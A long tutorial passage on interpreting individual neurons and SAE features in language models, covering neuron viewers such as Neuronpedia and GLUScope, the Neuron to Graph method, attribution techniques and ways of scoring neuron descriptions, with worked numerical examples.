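The brain-neuron feature on Neuronpedia has a convincing list of promoted tokens, from " neurons" at 3.47 and " neuron" at 3.05 down to " dopamine" at 1.50. Its suppressed tokens begin with " Vend" (−0.85), "aid" (−0.77) and "weather" (−0.72). These have nothing obvious in common, and their values are small and close together. You would expect a list like this by chance when taking the lowest few values out of tens of thousands, so there is no point looking for a link between them.

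The promoted tokens can also show how general a unit is. For the "density" feature, they include the Chinese word for density and the Greek letter ρ, its symbol in physics. A feature for the English spelling alone would be unlikely to promote either.

The panel covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output. In a one-layer model this is nearly the whole effect, because only the final normalisation and the output table come after the MLP. A neuron in an early layer of a large model may mostly affect later layers, so its token list can look random even if the neuron has a clear function. The "promoted" and "suppressed" labels are also correct only when the activation is positive. When a gated neuron's activation is negative, the neuron lowers the scores of the "promoted" tokens and raises those of the "suppressed" ones.

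### The description

Another language model writes most descriptions, using a small part of the evidence. In the method Neuronpedia developed for its own pages, that model gets 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token, and the ten tokens the neuron promotes most. The description therefore can't take into account a word 60 tokens before the peak or anything the neuron does at lower activations.

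Two descriptions of the same neuron can be quite different. For neuron 0 in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia shows GPT-4 Turbo's description, "words that indicate personal names or locations", and one from GPT-5 about a specific NBA player and sequences of repeated numerals. Each could be right about part of what activates the neuron, if it is polysemantic, or both could be wrong. Neither has a score, which would measure how well the description predicts the neuron's activations. A description with a score isn't necessarily good, since OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority of its descriptions scored poorly.

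Descriptions are still useful for searching a large collection, and as first guesses to test.

### The box for trying new text

Some viewers have a box that runs the model on any sentence the reader types and colours the result. The reader can use it to test a guess, and it helps to write down the expected result first. For neuron 456, putting " love the" into a sentence about contract law would show whether the neuron activates outside craft blogs. Typing "I adore the" would show whether it also activates on the sentiment without the word " love". A few sentences like these can disprove a bad description in a minute, but they can't show what else the neuron responds to, because the reader only tries what comes to mind.

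The typed text also has to contain the intended tokens. The token " love", with a leading space, usually differs from "love" at the start of a text, and a rarer synonym may split into several tokens. A neuron that doesn't respond to the synonym might have responded if the synonym were a single token.

The search box needs a running copy of the model, so it doesn't work on some pages. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* page, for a December 2023 release, has a search box but says that inference is not enabled.

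### Which viewers to use in late 2026

OpenAI's original neuron viewer still has one of the fullest sets of panels, but it covers only old models. OpenAI released it in May 2023 for GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, and added GPT-2 Small that July using a slightly different method. Besides the panels above, OpenAI provides the tokens on which each neuron has its highest average activation, and the neurons in earlier and later layers with the strongest connections to it.

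In August 2023, OpenAI found that it had recorded the activations with an optimised version of GELU instead of GPT-2's original one. For GPT-2 Small, half of the values were off by more than 0.009, and one in a thousand by more than 0.17. These errors won't hide a clear pattern in the top examples, but anyone who recomputes a stored example will get slightly different numbers. The viewer's data is in OpenAI's public cloud storage, and the last recorded code change was in March 2024, so it's wise to check that a few pages still load before planning work around it.

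OpenAI's next version is part of *transformer-debugger* (2024), a tool for investigating why a small model produced one token and not another. The tool has pages for neurons, attention heads and SAE features in GPT-2 models, and lets users change a component while the model runs. It takes more effort to use than a website because the user has to install the code and start two programs, a server that runs the model and a browser app that displays the pages. The last recorded code change is from June 2024. The server reads some of its data from OpenAI's public storage, so even a local copy depends partly on OpenAI.

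Neuronpedia is much more current. In October 2026, its home page listed about 40 models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But most of its releases are collections of SAE features or similar learned units. Its search covers more than 50 million of these, so the 8.6 million neurons mentioned earlier are a small part of its contents. Its *GPT2-Small* page lists six releases, all SAE work. The old pages for individual GPT-2 neurons still exist, but a visitor has to know the layer and index to find one.

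There are two collections of neurons for Llama 3. The web viewer for *Exploring Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons* shows the 32 snippets per neuron described earlier. Some of the neurons respond to quite abstract patterns, such as one in layer 15 for removing something to relieve a bad situation. However, the viewer shows only the highest activations, and Llama's neurons are gated, so they can also have strongly negative activations that the viewer leaves out.

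Transluce, an independent research lab, includes both the most positive and the most negative examples in its neuron database for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choi and colleagues point out one neuron whose most negative examples mention Portland, Puget Sound and a town in Washington state. Its most positive examples include mentions of the eastern Sierra and the east coast, and a time stamp that matches US Eastern time. A reader who saw only the positive examples would call this a neuron for "east" and miss that the west coast drives it just as far in the negative direction.

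| Viewer | Models | Panels for a neuron | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscope | 25 older models | Top 20 texts, little else | Website, no recent models |
| OpenAI's neuron viewer | GPT-2 XL, GPT-2 Small | Top, lower and random examples, tokens, descriptions, connected neurons | Website, code last changed March 2024 |
| Transformer Debugger | GPT-2 models | Much the same, plus interventions | Runs locally, code last changed June 2024 |
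| Neuronpedia | About 40, mostly SAE features | Top examples, tokens, density, descriptions, test box on some pages | Active |
| Llama-3-8B viewer | Llama-3-8B | Top 32 snippets, positive only | Website |
| Transluce | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Positive and negative examples, descriptions with scores | Open data and code |
| GLUScope | OLMo-7B | Examples and frequencies for each sign combination | Website for selected neurons, open data and code |

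A researcher whose model isn't in the table can make pages with existing libraries. TransformerLens gives access to a model's activations, and CircuitsVis colours the tokens. Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope with these two, and also mention Ecco, another visualisation library. A researcher who starts from a prediction can use LM-Debugger, which shows the neurons most active on that prediction and lets the user adjust them.

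### The "again" neuron in GLUScope

Neuron 456's top examples make its pattern clear, but those for L31/N9634 of OLMo-7B, the "again" neuron from the opening section, are misleading. Finding that neuron's pattern requires GLUScope's separate lists.

GLUScope's data comes from a random sample of Dolma, an open training corpus. Gerstner and Schütze ran the model on 45,734 texts of at most 1,024 tokens each, about 20 million tokens in total. Each neuron's page starts with a table that has one column for each combination of signs. Each column gives the combination's frequency and the highest, lowest and average value of four quantities, labelled with their TransformerLens names. The gate reading is "hook_pre", the input reading is "hook_pre_linear", the gate reading after the Swish function is "swish", and the final activation is "hook_post". Below the table, the page shows 16 examples for each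 entry. Each example stops two tokens after the token of interest.

Gerstner and Schütze already knew from the weights that this neuron's output vector promotes "again" and that its gate and input weights both point the opposite way, towards "minus again". Because these two sets of weights are so similar, the gate and input readings should have the same sign on most tokens, which would make the activation positive. But the weights don't show whether the neuron is strongly active when "again" is a likely next word or when it is an unlikely one.

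GLUScope's page for the neuron gives these results:

| Gate | Input | Share of tokens | Activation | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Under 15% | Positive, up to 3.48 | "door" before "often", the end of "volcanoes" before "body" |
| + | − | 67.7% | Negative, down to −5.12 | Tokens before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later" |
| − | + | Under 15% | Negative | No obvious pattern |
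| − | − | 17.34% | Positive, at most 1.58 | Tokens where "again" fits, such as "once" |

The expectation from the weights was wrong. The activation is negative on at least two thirds of the tokens, so the neuron usually makes "again" less likely. The strongest positive activations, on "door" and "volcanoes", have no visible connection to "again". A connection appears only in the weaker positive activations that come from two negative readings. In those cases "again" is often the correct or at least a plausible next token, and the neuron adds to a score that is already high.

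Because of the shape of Swish, a very strong match with "again" produces a smaller activation than a modest match with its opposite. When the residual stream already points towards "again", the gate and input readings are both negative, because their weights point the other way. Swish of a negative number never goes below about −0.28, so the activation can't exceed 0.28 times the size of the input reading. Reaching 1.58 takes an input reading of about −5.7 or lower. When the residual stream points away from "again", both readings are positive and the activation isn't limited in this way. A gate reading of 2 and an input reading of 2 already give 1.76 × 2 = 3.52, slightly more than the highest activation that GLUScope recorded for this neuron.

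A list ranked by activation would therefore be full of texts like the "door" and "volcanoes" ones. Gerstner and Schütze note that Neuroscope's method would have missed the link to "again" for this reason. A second list for the most negative activations, like Transluce's, would have added only the adverbs. Sampling from lower activation ranges wouldn't have separated the cases reliably either, because an activation of 1 can come from two positive readings or two negative ones.

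The hidden case, in which two negative readings produce a positive activation, accounts for 17.34 per cent of tokens. The two combinations without an exact figure in the table share the remaining 14.96 per cent, so positive activations make up at most 32.3 per cent of tokens. About 54 per cent or more of those activations therefore come from two negative readings, a combination that a conventional top list would have left out.

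Even so, "again" can't explain all of that activity. The two readings are both negative on about 3.5 million of the 20 million tokens, and "again" is a plausible next word after far fewer tokens than that. Most of these activations must therefore have some other explanation, though many may be too small to matter. GLUScope shows only the 16 strongest.

The adverbs are also unexplained. Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious link between them and "again". But the neuron lowers the score of "again" just before a different adverb appears, so perhaps it helps the model choose between adverbs that could fill the same place in a sentence. The examples can't confirm this. To test it, one would have to ablate the neuron on such sentences and see whether "again" becomes more likely and "instead" or "later" less likely.

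GLUScope's website has only a few selected neurons, but anyone can make a page for another OLMo-7B neuron from the published data in 30 to 60 seconds. Adding a new model takes much longer. Recording OLMo-7B took about five days on one A100 GPU, at roughly 46 tokens per second, compared with about 12,000 for the Llama-3-8B collection. Gerstner and Schütze say that better code could probably shorten the recording time. For their 2025 paper, they stored only the highest and lowest activations, which took about 25 hours on a smaller GPU.

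The tool doesn't work for mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek's, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. The pages also lack a panel for promoted tokens and a link from each example to its source document, both of which Gerstner and Schütze plan to add. For now, the published data includes the document numbers.

### Common mistakes and their signs

Beginners on Neuronpedia often mistake an SAE feature for a neuron. The page's settings show which it is. For a feature, they include the total number of features, such as 16,384, and often a location such as "hook_resid_post", which means the SAE reads the residual stream rather than the MLP's neurons. The descriptions don't help, because the models that write them call features neurons too. For example, the description of feature 92 in one GPT-2 Small collection is about "Neuron 4".

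The "Neuron Alignment" panel on some feature pages is also confusing. For one Gemma feature, Neuronpedia lists index 381 first, with a value of 0.13 and 0.7 per cent of the total weight. The SAE reads the residual stream, so index 381 is one number in that stream, not an MLP neuron. Its 0.7 per cent share also means the feature's direction is spread over many such numbers, so you would learn little from looking up this one.

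A description can also be written without any evidence. The one that mentions "Neuron 4" also states that the excerpts contained no non-zero activations. Other descriptions consist of the describing model's working notes. One on Neuronpedia includes a reminder that an explanation should have 3 to 20 words. Another there goes through "Pak", "itt" and "of" before suggesting a common thread. That thread, introductory tokens or abbreviations and what commonly follows them, is so vague that it would fit almost any neuron. Readers can recognize such descriptions because they discuss excerpts, instructions or lists of tokens instead of naming a kind of text. These descriptions still appear in search results, where only their first few words may be visible.

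A unit may still fire even if its page says "No Known Activations", so the message should be checked against the density. The Neuronpedia page for the brain-neuron feature shows this message alongside a density of 0.033 per cent, which would be about 1,000 active tokens in a corpus of three million. The examples must therefore exist, and they probably failed to load.

If a viewer scales colours to each neuron's own maximum, a neuron that peaks at 0.3 looks as vivid as one that peaks at 12, so readers need the printed numbers to compare neurons. Gaps in the text, especially around apostrophes and quotation marks, usually come from the tokenizer, which can split a curly apostrophe into two tokens that can't be displayed separately. A coloured gap may therefore mean the neuron is responding to ordinary punctuation.

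It's easy to open the wrong neuron, because some software counts layers and neurons from zero and some from one. The best check is to run a stored example through the model again and compare the new activations with the stored ones. If the values are slightly off everywhere, the cause is probably numerical, as with OpenAI's GELU. Larger differences may mean that the marker at the start of the text is missing. If the peak is on a different word, the layer or neuron index is probably off by one.

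## Finding which words in a text make a neuron fire

The colours in a viewer show where a neuron is active, but not which earlier words made it active. For neuron 456, the coloured token is " the", but the word that activates the neuron is " love", one token earlier. Most readers would spot that after a few examples, but they would probably miss a word 200 tokens before the peak. Finding such words reliably requires changing the text and measuring the activation again.

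*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for these words. Its method, N2G, takes the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, removes the parts that aren't needed to activate it, and combines the rest into a graph. The graph lists the tokens on which the neuron fires and, for each one, the earlier tokens that must also be present. Because the graph has a fixed structure, a program can search it for a word or compare it with another neuron's graph.

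### Cutting the text down

One of their graphs is for a neuron in layer 1 that fires on " except" if certain other tokens come before it. Suppose a long article contains "everyone in town except the mayor", and the neuron's activation peaks at 5.0 on " except". The activations in this example are made up.

N2G finds the peak token and discards everything after it, since later tokens can't affect its activation. It then removes the earlier tokens too and puts them back one at a time, running the model again after each one. It stops when the activation reaches half its original value, here 2.5.

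| Text given to the model | Activation on " except" |
|---|---|
| except | 0.8 |
| town except | 0.9 |
| in town except | 1.1 |
| everyone in town except | 4.0 |

The article is now four tokens long. Something in the discarded text had raised the activation from 4.0 to 5.0, and the graph will not include it. With a threshold of one half, up to half of a neuron's activation can depend on words that N2G removes.

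### Masking each word

Some of the remaining tokens may be there only because they stand between the peak and a word that matters. N2G therefore replaces each token in turn with a padding token, a special token with no meaning of its own, and measures the activation at the peak again:

importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked ÷ activation with the token in place)

If masking " everyone" lowers the activation from 4.0 to 1.0, the importance of " everyone" is 1 − 1.0/4.0 = 0.75. If masking " in" lowers the activation only to 3.8 and masking " town" lowers it to 3.6, their importances are 0.05 and 0.10.

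The equation printed in *Neuron to Graph* has this fraction upside down. It would give " everyone" an importance of 1 − 4.0/1.0 = −3, although according to the accompanying text, a large drop in activation means the token is important. An earlier workshop paper, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), has the fraction the right way up. Anyone who programs the printed version will misread the results, because in the correct formula −3 means that the token suppresses the neuron, and masking it raises the activation, for example from 1.0 to 4.0.

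In the workshop paper, a token needs an importance of about 0.75 to enter the graph, so " everyone" barely qualifies. This threshold is strict for a neuron that adds up contributions from several words. If three words each account for 30 per cent of an activation of 4.0, masking any one of them lowers it to 2.8. Each word then has an importance of 0.3, so none enters the graph, and the graph wrongly shows a neuron that fires on the peak token in any context.

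Masking can also overstate a word's importance. A model rarely sees a padding token in the middle of a sentence, so part of the drop in activation may come from the strange input rather than the missing word. Replacing the word with several ordinary words, one at a time, and averaging the results is a useful check.

### Trying substitutes and storing the paths

So far the example shows only that " everyone" works. To find other words that do, N2G masks each important token and has DistilBERT, a small model that fills gaps in text, suggest likely replacements. N2G keeps a replacement if the activation at the peak is still at least half of what it was in the shortened text. Suppose DistilBERT suggests " everybody", " nobody" and " tourists", and the activations are 3.7, 3.2 and 1.2. The activation in the shortened text was 4.0, so N2G keeps the first two, which are above 2.0, and rejects "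 tourists".

These two thresholds multiply. A shortened text may have only half of the original activation, and a substitute only half of that, so a kept example's activation can be as low as a quarter of the original.

N2G then divides each activation by the highest one on record for the neuron (5.0 in this example) and stores the results as paths:

| Path, read backwards from the peak | Stored activation |
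|---|---|
| " except", any token, any token, " everyone" | 0.80 |
| " except", any token, any token, " everybody" | 0.74 |
| " except", any token, any token, " nobody" | 0.64 |

N2G stores the paths in a trie, a tree in which sequences that start the same way share a branch. These three share everything up to the last step. To predict the neuron's activation on a new token, N2G looks for that token at the top of the trie and then works backwards through the text. For "nobody in Paris except", all four steps match and the prediction is 0.64. If a text matches several paths, the later version of N2G returns the highest stored activation, while the workshop version returns the one from the longest path.

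The prediction for "everyone except" is zero because the path requires exactly two tokens between those words. Unless another example has the right spacing, the graph misses what is probably the most common phrase that activates the neuron. Readers can't see this in the published pictures because N2G leaves out the "any token" steps when it draws a graph. The picture would show an arrow from " everyone" to " except", so it would look more general than the trie that makes the predictions.

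### How well the graphs predict

Foote and colleagues tested N2G on a model with six layers of 3,072 neurons, or 18,432 in total. Building a graph for every neuron took about 48 hours on one T4 GPU, or 9.4 seconds each. For each neuron, they built the graph from a random ten of Neuroscope's 20 top texts and tested it on the other ten. They counted the neuron as firing on a token if its activation was more than half its maximum.

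Two simpler methods served as baselines for the graphs. A token table stores the highest activation for each token in the ten texts used to build the graph, ignoring context. A phrase table works the same way, except that the five preceding tokens must also match exactly. Precision is the share of predicted firings that actually occurred, recall is the share of actual firings that the method predicted, and F1 combines the two into one number that is low if either is low.

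Each cell below gives the figures for N2G, the token table and the phrase table, in that order.

| Layer | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 / 0.53 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.45 / 0.97 | 0.84 / 0.89 / 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.65 / 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.36 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.90 / 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.55 / 0.37 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.29 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.85 / 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.18 | 0.45 / 0.23 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.82 / 0.16 |
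| 4 | 0.38 / 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.39 / 0.22 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.78 / 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.37 / 0.27 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.20 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 0.81 / 0.26 |

N2G has the best F1 in every layer. Its recall is a little below the token table's, but its precision is much higher, so the context it finds does help predict when a neuron fires. However, the graphs are good only in the first two or three layers. By layer 5, the average precision is 0.38, so false alarms outnumber correct predictions for a typical neuron.

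The reported F1 scores are lower than those calculated from the average precision and recall, because Foote and colleagues calculated F1 for each neuron before averaging. An average precision of 0.67 and recall of 0.84 would give an F1 of 0.75, but the reported score is 0.68. The gap is wider in layer 5, where the averages would give 0.49 and the reported score is 0.37. Many graphs in that layer probably do well on either precision or recall and badly on the other.

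Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to the kind of neuron found in later layers. A layer-0 neuron often needs one earlier word or none, while a layer-3 neuron in the workshop paper responds to the subject of software licensing, which people can write about in many ways. Ten texts cover only a few of those ways. Foote and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in larger models, but that may not be true of early layers. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, in the lower half of a network, fewer different tokens or short phrases account for 95 per cent of a neuron's activations in larger models than in smaller ones.

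### Why these scores are flattering

All the test texts come from the 20 that activate the neuron most, so the scores measure how well a graph predicts the neuron's activations on those texts. They don't measure whether it can predict weaker activations, or whether it correctly predicts no activation on ordinary text. The workshop paper acknowledges the first limit. The task is also easier than usual in this model because its activation function, SoLU, discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once and so tends to produce neurons with a single meaning.

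Foote and colleagues also say that they computed the scores only on tokens where the neuron fired. Taken literally, this would give every graph a precision of 1, because no prediction of firing could be wrong. The workshop paper explains more clearly that they treated firing and not firing as two classes and scored each separately. For 50 random neurons per layer, both precision and recall on the non-firing tokens were between 0.99 and 1.0. Leaving these scores out of the main results makes sense, because a graph that never predicted firing would score just as well.

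But a recall of 0.99 on non-firing tokens means false alarms on about 1 per cent of them, and nearly all tokens in ordinary text are non-firing. If a neuron fires on one token in 3,000 and a graph catches 85 per cent of those firings, then in a million tokens the graph catches 283 of the neuron's 333 firings but also produces about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision is less than 3 per cent. The false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary text, which shares fewer words with the examples in the graph, but even at a tenth of the rate the precision would be only 22 per cent.

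The two halves of the data may also overlap. In layer 5, the phrase table has a recall of 0.26, so on average about a quarter of the firings in the test texts come at the end of a six-token string that also occurs in the building texts. Foote and colleagues attribute recall's rise in later layers to neurons that need longer and more specific context, but copied pages and standard phrases would produce the same result and also raise N2G's scores. Removing near-duplicates before splitting the texts would show how much they affect the scores.

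*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes a stricter test on SAE features in GPT-2 Small. The test builds each graph from up to 16 random non-zero activations of a feature, rather than its highest ones, and measures recall on another 16. This version of N2G also checks whether a feature depends on position, by adding a padding token at the start of the text to see if the activation changes. Results varied widely between features. One that seems to respond to pranks and puns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while one that is active on some digits in dates, codes and usernames had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. The paper concludes that N2G can capture only very simple patterns.

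### Context from far back

Foote and colleagues also measured how a neuron's activation changes as they remove the earlier tokens one by one. The average over 100 neurons in a layer falls smoothly, and it falls more slowly in later layers because neurons there need more context. But an individual neuron's activation usually stays level for a while and then jumps at a particular word.

One neuron in layer 4 needs the five-token text "category: reptiles" immediately around the peak. It also depends on the token "idae", the end of scientific names such as Gekkonidae, the gecko family. This token can be at almost any distance from the peak, and wherever it occurs, activation jumps, with a matching jump in the importance found by masking. A reader looking at the peak would see a reptile label and have no reason to look for part of a Latin name much earlier in the text.

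The graph for this neuron shows "idae" leading to the label, with no distances. This is an accurate summary for a human reader, but it is less useful for predicting activations because the underlying trie stores a fixed number of steps for each example. If the stored paths have "idae" 12, 20 and 31 tokens back, and a new text has it 37 tokens back, none of the paths match.

### Separate graphs for separate meanings

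A polysemantic neuron's graph often has several disconnected parts. In one example from Foote and colleagues, one part covers variations on the Dutch phrase "de betrokken", another covers variations on the English "a fun, over the top", and a third covers the Swedish "kollegers berättigade". A single description of this neuron would have to be a list or be too vague to be useful, but the graph shows each pattern separately.

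Counting the pieces of a neuron's N2G graph is an unreliable way to count its meanings. N2G matches exact tokens, so a neuron for a single idea expressed in French and German would have a graph in two pieces. Two unrelated patterns can end up in one piece if they share a common token in the same place. A graph built from only ten texts can easily miss a meaning that is rare among the neuron's top examples.

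The shape of a connected graph can also show which context a neuron depends on. In one graph, many different words lead to the token "out", which then leads to two tokens on which the neuron fires. The neuron never fires on "out" itself, but "out" must be present for it to fire. A viewer that colours tokens by activation would leave "out" uncoloured in every example.

### Words that must be absent

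Masking finds words that a neuron depends on to fire, but it can't find words that would have stopped it from firing, because texts with such words rarely reach the top of the list. For example, if a neuron fires on "bank" unless "river" came earlier, none of its top texts will mention a river, and its graph will predict firing on every "bank".

This kind of rule seems to be common. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied features in the attention layers of GPT-2 Small. About 100 rules of the form "this earlier token, then this later one" describe most of the features well. But more than a quarter of the features in the first layer also have absence rules, in which an earlier word cancels an effect, and a few features depend on counts. Friedman and colleagues found that people and automatic methods often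 explain such features misleadingly or incompletely when they work from examples. For a neuron, the remedy is to mask words in texts where the peak token occurs but the activation is low, and to look for words with strongly negative importance.

Another test is to insert words into unrelated text. If " everyone in town except" activates the neuron in the middle of a tax memo, those words are enough by themselves, which masking can't establish. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied SAE features that seemed to respond to reasoning. They took a few of the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became active. Many were probably detecting words such as "wait" and "but", which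 are common in written-out reasoning. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by its strongest result, which makes a positive result more likely. For the features that had not reacted, they used a language model, which found paraphrases of the most activating texts that kept the reasoning but suppressed the activation.

A program can also try every token in the vocabulary in a few short templates. With 50,000 tokens and six templates, that takes 300,000 very short runs. For one SAE feature described in *From Input to Output* (2026), this scan found the PHP keyword "endforeach", which ranked first in five of the six templates and second in the other but did not occur in any of the feature's stored examples. The scan complements DistilBERT well, because DistilBERT only suggests words that fit the sentence. It can still miss a unit that needs more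 context than the templates provide.

### Newer models and faster methods

At 9.4 seconds per neuron, N2G would take 50 days for the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3-8B, even if that model ran as fast as the small one. Recent work mostly uses attribution instead, which estimates every token's importance at once. In their later paper *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers behind the sparse neuron circuits calculate, for each token,

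contribution = token's vector · gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to that vector

If the vector is (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the contribution is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for every token in the text.

Arora and colleagues applied this to 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using each neuron's 20 strongest positive and negative examples from 1,000 web pages. The eight tokens before the peak explained most neurons well only in the first three layers. This fits N2G's decline after the early layers, and it suggests that descriptions based on a short window around the peak can miss relevant context. They cut the pages to 128 tokens, so they could not have detected dependence on text further back than that.

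In later layers, most of the contribution comes from the marker at the start of the text. Arora and colleagues suspect this is related to attention sinks, where attention goes to the first token when there is no useful information to retrieve. They leave the marker out of their results, so the contributions they show for the words may add up to less than half of the total. N2G should therefore put the marker back at the start of every shortened text.

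*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) uses attribution to produce patterns much like N2G's. The paper studies transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using only a few of their many units at a time. For each unit, the method calculates how much each earlier token contributed to the unit's activation through each attention head, then masks all tokens except those that contributed unusually strongly. One unit in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires on various nouns and names with no obvious connection. The tokens left after masking are words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter", or an earlier mention of the same thing, so the unit seems to respond to things the text has already introduced.

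Golimblevskaia and colleagues also separate a unit's meanings by grouping examples in which the same heads and earlier units contributed. Two texts with no words in common can therefore be in the same group, which a neuron graph doesn't allow. Units averaged 1.05 groups in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7 and about 3 in layers 12 and 21. Some groups are variants of one meaning, so these numbers probably overstate polysemanticity.

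The same study looked for units that fire on particular tokens without any context. It confirmed this for 58.8 per cent of the units in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. The rest may need context, or the method may have failed to find their tokens. Either way, a list of single words would not adequately describe most units in the two newer models.

Attribution that treats the attention pattern as fixed is faster than masking but can miss words that masking finds. It doesn't count a word's effect on where later tokens attend, whereas masking reruns the whole model and includes that effect. A sensible compromise is to use attribution to choose ten or twenty candidate tokens and then mask only those.

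*Semantic Regexes* (2025) partly solves N2G's other main weakness, its reliance on exact matching. In its pattern language, one element can match all forms of a word, and a condition can limit matches to a context such as politics. A language model reads the activating examples and writes the pattern. These patterns are more general than a trie, but they are harder to test automatically because deciding whether a text is political, for example, takes judgement.

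### Gated neurons

N2G needs some changes for the gated neurons in most current models. The peak activation may be negative, in which case the search should start from the lowest activation. The importance formula still works as long as the sign stays the same. For example, a change from −4.0 to −1.0 also gives an importance of 0.75. If masking a word flips the gate reading from 2 to −2 and leaves the input reading at 3, the activation goes from 5.28 to −0.72 and the importance is 1.14. If both readings flip, the activation is 0.72 and the importance is 0.86. These importance scores are similar even though masking changed one reading in the first case and both in the second, so it is better to record the gate and input readings separately for every masked word.

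A shortened text can also pass N2G's test with the neuron in a different state from the original. The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B reaches at most 1.58 when both of its readings are negative, so N2G would accept any shortened text with an activation of at least half that, 0.79. Two positive readings of about 1.04 each are enough to reach this threshold, and the graph could then list words that have nothing to do with "again". To prevent this, N2G should also require both readings to keep their original signs.

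## Checking whether a description of a neuron is right

A program can check an N2G graph directly, because the graph predicts an activation for every token. Most descriptions of neurons are looser phrases such as "days of the week", which can fit all of the examples that activate the neuron most strongly and still be wrong.

### One unit, several patterns

For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual BERT units in each of four corpora, and had annotators look for a pattern in each set. Unit 221 had a clear pattern in one corpus and a different, equally clear one in another. Someone who had only one of those corpora would have had no reason to doubt the pattern they saw.

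The annotators also judged sets of random sentences. They reported a pattern for 80 per cent of the units but for only 14 per cent of the random sets, so most of the patterns were probably real. But the units averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

These units were single numbers in the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a marker at the start of the text, not MLP neurons, so the figure of 2.5 may not hold for neurons. But people read neurons' top examples in the same way, and the causes of the illusion can affect neurons too.

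One cause is that a corpus covers only a small part of possible English. Suppose a unit's value is three times how legal a text is plus twice how musical it is, with each quality running from 0 to 1. The top examples are the most legal texts in a corpus of court rulings, with values near 3, and the most musical texts in a corpus of concert reviews, with values near 2. Each set looks clean but shows only half of what the unit responds to. Comparing the peaks, as suggested earlier for server logs, wouldn't reveal the problem because 2 and 3 are so close, so one has to compare the patterns as well.

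BERT's vectors make this worse because similar sentences have similar vectors. The few sentences that lie furthest in any direction are therefore often close to each other and share a topic, even if the direction as a whole has no simple meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion for combinations of units. People also see patterns in noise, as the 14 per cent for random sentences shows.

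### Four tests

GPT-4 wrote the description "days of the week" for a neuron in GPT-2 XL. There are four ways to test a description like this, roughly in order of effort:

1. **Unseen text.** Use the description to predict the neuron's activations on text that played no part in writing it, preferably from another corpus. This catches patterns that belong to the corpus.
2. **The whole range.** Include tokens on which the neuron is moderately active, weakly active and off.
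3. **Near misses.** Write sentences that almost fit the description, such as ones about months, and sentences that fit it in an unusual way, such as one that begins with "Thursday". This shows where the pattern stops.
4. **Intervention.** Change the neuron's activation and see whether the model's output changes as the description implies.

Only an intervention gives evidence about what the neuron does to the output.

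### Scoring a description by simulation

OpenAI automated the test on unseen text in 2023 and ran it on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The method has three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives excerpts from the 20 that activate the neuron most, out of 50,000, with an activation from 0 to 10 beside each token. It writes a description.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives the description and new text without activations, and estimates the activation at each token. If it gives the number 8 a probability of 70 per cent and the number 6 a probability of 30 per cent, the estimate is 7.4.
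3. **Score.** A program calculates the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. This is the simulation score.

With real activations a and predictions p, whose averages are ā and p̄, the correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 1 and 0, and the predictions from a good description are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The averages are 1.8 and 2. The numerator is 62 and the denominator is √(48.8 × 80) = 62.5, so the score is 0.99.

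| | Values on the five tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0, 0, 8, 1, 0 | |
| Predictions from a good description | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0.99 |
| Predictions from an over-broad description | 0, 6, 10, 6, 0 | 0.77 |

The over-broad description predicts strong activations on two tokens where the neuron is nearly or completely off. It still scores 46.4 ÷ 60.6 = 0.77, because it predicts the peak correctly and the peak has the most effect on the correlation. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 would score 0.99 as well, although they put the peak at 1 instead of 8.

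OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but says most of these neurons are "not very interesting". Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151. Scores are lower in later layers and much lower when the model being studied is larger. GPT-4's descriptions also scored lower than descriptions written by people.

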